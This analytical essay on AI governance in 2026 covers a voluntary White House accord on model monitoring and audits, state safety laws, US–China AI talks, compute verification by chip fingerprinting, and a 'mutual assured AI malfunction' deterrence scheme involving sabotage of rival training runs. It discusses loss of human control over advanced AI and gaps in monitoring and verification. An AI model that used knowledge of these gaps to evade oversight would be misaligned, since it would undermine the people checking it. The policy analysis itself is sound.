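On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments with four layers. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check the monitoring. An outside auditor would check both, and an independent board committee would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

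If the auditor finds a breach, the company's own directors are supposed to correct it, but they may also benefit from it. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it contains a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules about who may carry them out, but her question is a good one because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

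At the end of November the accord was two months old and still voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* had reported at the signing that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that a meeting on 3 December set dates for some of the steps. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the company would still face no penalty for missing them.

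A company that lied about its progress might be in more trouble, because the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A public promise can therefore give an outside enforcer something to use against a company, much as compromising information gives thieves something to use against each other. This works best when a company falsely claims to have hired an auditor. It works less well when a company openly abandons its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, because the company hasn't deceived anyone about what it is doing now.

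### When the law supplies the bond

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The fine turns a voluntary promise into a small bond. Reputation aside, it would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the developer, even if the state detected every one. Developers can also change their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes.

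The Decoder reports that Anthropic has supported several transparency bills, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. A state law with outside audits, such as SB 315, may raise both the chance that a breach is discovered and the penalty for it. For the developer in the table, an 80% chance of discovery would deter the breach only if the penalty was at least $250 million. If auditors also wrongly accused an honest developer 5% of the time, the penalty would have to be about $267 million, and honest developers could expect to lose an average of over $13 million per audit.

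Amodei went further in an essay in June. The Decoder reports that he wanted mandatory tests by outside experts for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. This penalty grows with the value of the model, whereas a fixed fine deters less as AI becomes more profitable. The power to block or withdraw models also means the agency can do more harm by mistake.

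None of this helps much if the developer's main rival is in another country. An American regulator can block an American model, but not one that a Chinese company trains and sells in China.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They then agreed to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the talks to cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

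An incident channel can be useful even between governments that lie to each other. If an AI system in one country accidentally attacks a hospital in the other, a quick explanation may prevent retaliation. In the bond condition, this lowers the chance of punishing honest conduct. But a government that had ordered the attack could use the same channel to claim it was an accident, so the other side would still want evidence.

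Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that they agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a person involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this along with an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement is broader and less specific. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

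Neither government could easily catch the other breaking the commitment. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer thought about a target or just approved the software's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Without a definition, the governments might also disagree about what counts as a breach.

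The next AI dialogue between the US and China was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), by Gilad Abiri, published in Caixin on 24 November, suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press article carried by WPXI, reviewed relations between the two countries on 1 December but did not mention whether the dialogue had taken place. By then the two countries were arguing about trade again. The US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China had called the restrictions "economic coercion".

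Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, each government has something to withhold if the other breaks its word. America, for example, could refuse to license more chips. But a quarrel over trade could also end cooperation on AI, even if both sides had kept their promises. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in December, so they were dealing with each other repeatedly, but on much more than AI.

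### Costly signals in AI policy

A government or company that really intends to restrain itself can try to prove it. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied research on signalling between states to AI. They distinguished four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or politically costly to break. Anthropic's pledge to pause was an example.
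- *Sunk costs* are costs that the sender pays at the start, such as the cost of building facilities for testing AI.
- *Installment costs* continue into the future, such as the cost of keeping a regular account of the chips in a data centre.
- *Reducible costs* are high at first, but the sender can recover them through its later conduct. Imbrie and colleagues' examples include investing in models whose workings people can understand more easily.

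A high cost alone does not satisfy Spence's condition. In the slowdown example, a sincere developer gains 2 points if its signal turns a race into a joint slowdown. A developer that plans to cheat gains 4, going from 4 points to 8. If the signal were a testing facility that cost either developer 3 points, only the cheat would pay for it. A useful signal would have to cost the sincere developer less than 2 points and the cheat more than 4.

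Sunk costs are therefore a poor way to identify sincere developers unless they are higher for insincere ones. Installment costs can work better, because an insincere developer that hosts inspectors every month must keep hiding what it is doing. Reducible costs are also promising, because a developer that tests its model carefully may benefit more from making the model understandable than one that skips the tests.

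Imbrie and colleagues cited Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude as an example of restraint. They argued that it showed a willingness to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that followed the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the rush around ChatGPT had drowned out that signal. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had complained to her about the paper.

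The delay was good evidence of how Anthropic weighed caution against speed in 2022, because the company gave up a chance to attract customers before its competitors did. A rival deciding whether to slow down in 2026 needs to know how Anthropic weighs them now, under much stronger competition. The withdrawal of the pause pledge is more recent evidence of that.

### What inspectors could check

Governments could rely less on signals if they could inspect each other's work. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten ways to detect unauthorized data centres or training runs. Five need little cooperation from the suspect: satellite images and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two use the chips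 themselves, which could report their location or activity.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit worked out how the chips might help. A large model is a list of billions of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training.

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint identifies the weights without revealing them.
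2. The developer keeps a record of the training run that produced them.
3. Inspectors later take a sample of chips and ask the developer to show that the fingerprints came from permitted training runs.
4. Governments track the sale of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 500 at random, the chance that they miss all 10,000 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But if the country uses 10,000 chips it never declared, inspectors will miss the run however many declared chips they check, which is why the fourth step matters.

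Such inspections could expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets, because confirming that a fingerprint belongs to a permitted run requires repeating part of the training with the real data and methods. The two sides would need a computer that neither could use to steal these secrets. Inspectors might also learn how a data centre is protected, which would help their government attack it.

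This problem is older than AI. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but that too much can give one side a military advantage. For some weapons, enough transparency to reveal cheating is already too much, so the two sides make no agreement even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If one layer fails, another may still detect cheating. But they warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

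Rivals could work on verification tools together. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared research areas by how far cooperation might spread dangerous capabilities, reveal secrets or create openings for sabotage. They found that verification research may be one of the more suitable areas. Working together would also help both sides trust the tools, since neither would want to use a monitoring device the other had designed alone.

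Counting chips could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but a developer that found a more efficient method could make the same progress with fewer chips. It also couldn't show whether a person was involved in a military decision. As with embedded evaluators, violations found by inspection have to lead to a penalty, and no court can fine the United States or China for training a model.

### Data centres as hostages

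Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a penalty that governments themselves could impose on each other. If one state tried to dominate the others with a vastly more capable AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly interfering with the training, then launch cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argued that the leading states are already in this position.

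The data centres would then be hostages. They are hard to hide and, like a good hostage, valuable to their owner but worthless to the enemy once destroyed. But no state has agreed to offer them as hostages, and each can try to hide or fortify its own. To make the threat more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended that states build data centres away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

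Their proposal deals with one weakness of repeated dealing. If a state gained a permanent lead, its rivals might no longer be able to punish it, so they would have to act before its project succeeded. They would be acting on suspicion and might attack a project that was never meant to dominate anyone.

The bond condition limits how often rivals can sabotage innocent projects by mistake. In the venture game, the gain from cheating equals the gain from cooperating, so a suitable bond exists only if a cheat is at least twice as likely as an honest player to lose it. If the gain from cheating is ten times the gain from cooperating, the cheat must be at least eleven times as likely to lose it. Suppose a lasting lead in AI is worth that much, and rivals would successfully sabotage 60% of real attempts to get one. They could then mistakenly sabotage at most about 5.5% of innocent projects before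 states would do better to abandon restraint.

Critics have focused on what rivals could see. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments watching chips and data centres might miss an advance in software, or mistake ordinary work for an attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that rapidly improve their successors with little human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that rivals might notice this too late, and would need to tie their threats to clearer limits that apply earlier.

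Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect observation. They are right that a state may hold back even if its rivals would probably miss the project, because losing its data centres would be so damaging. But, as with any bond, a larger penalty also makes false alarms worse. Inspections would give a wrongly suspected state a way to prove its innocence before anyone attacked.

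The penalty needed to deter a state also depends on how much the state expects to gain by winning the race. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 in which, VOA reports, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. A government that believed this would expect to gain less from winning, because it might lose control of what it had built, so a weaker threat would be enough to deter it.
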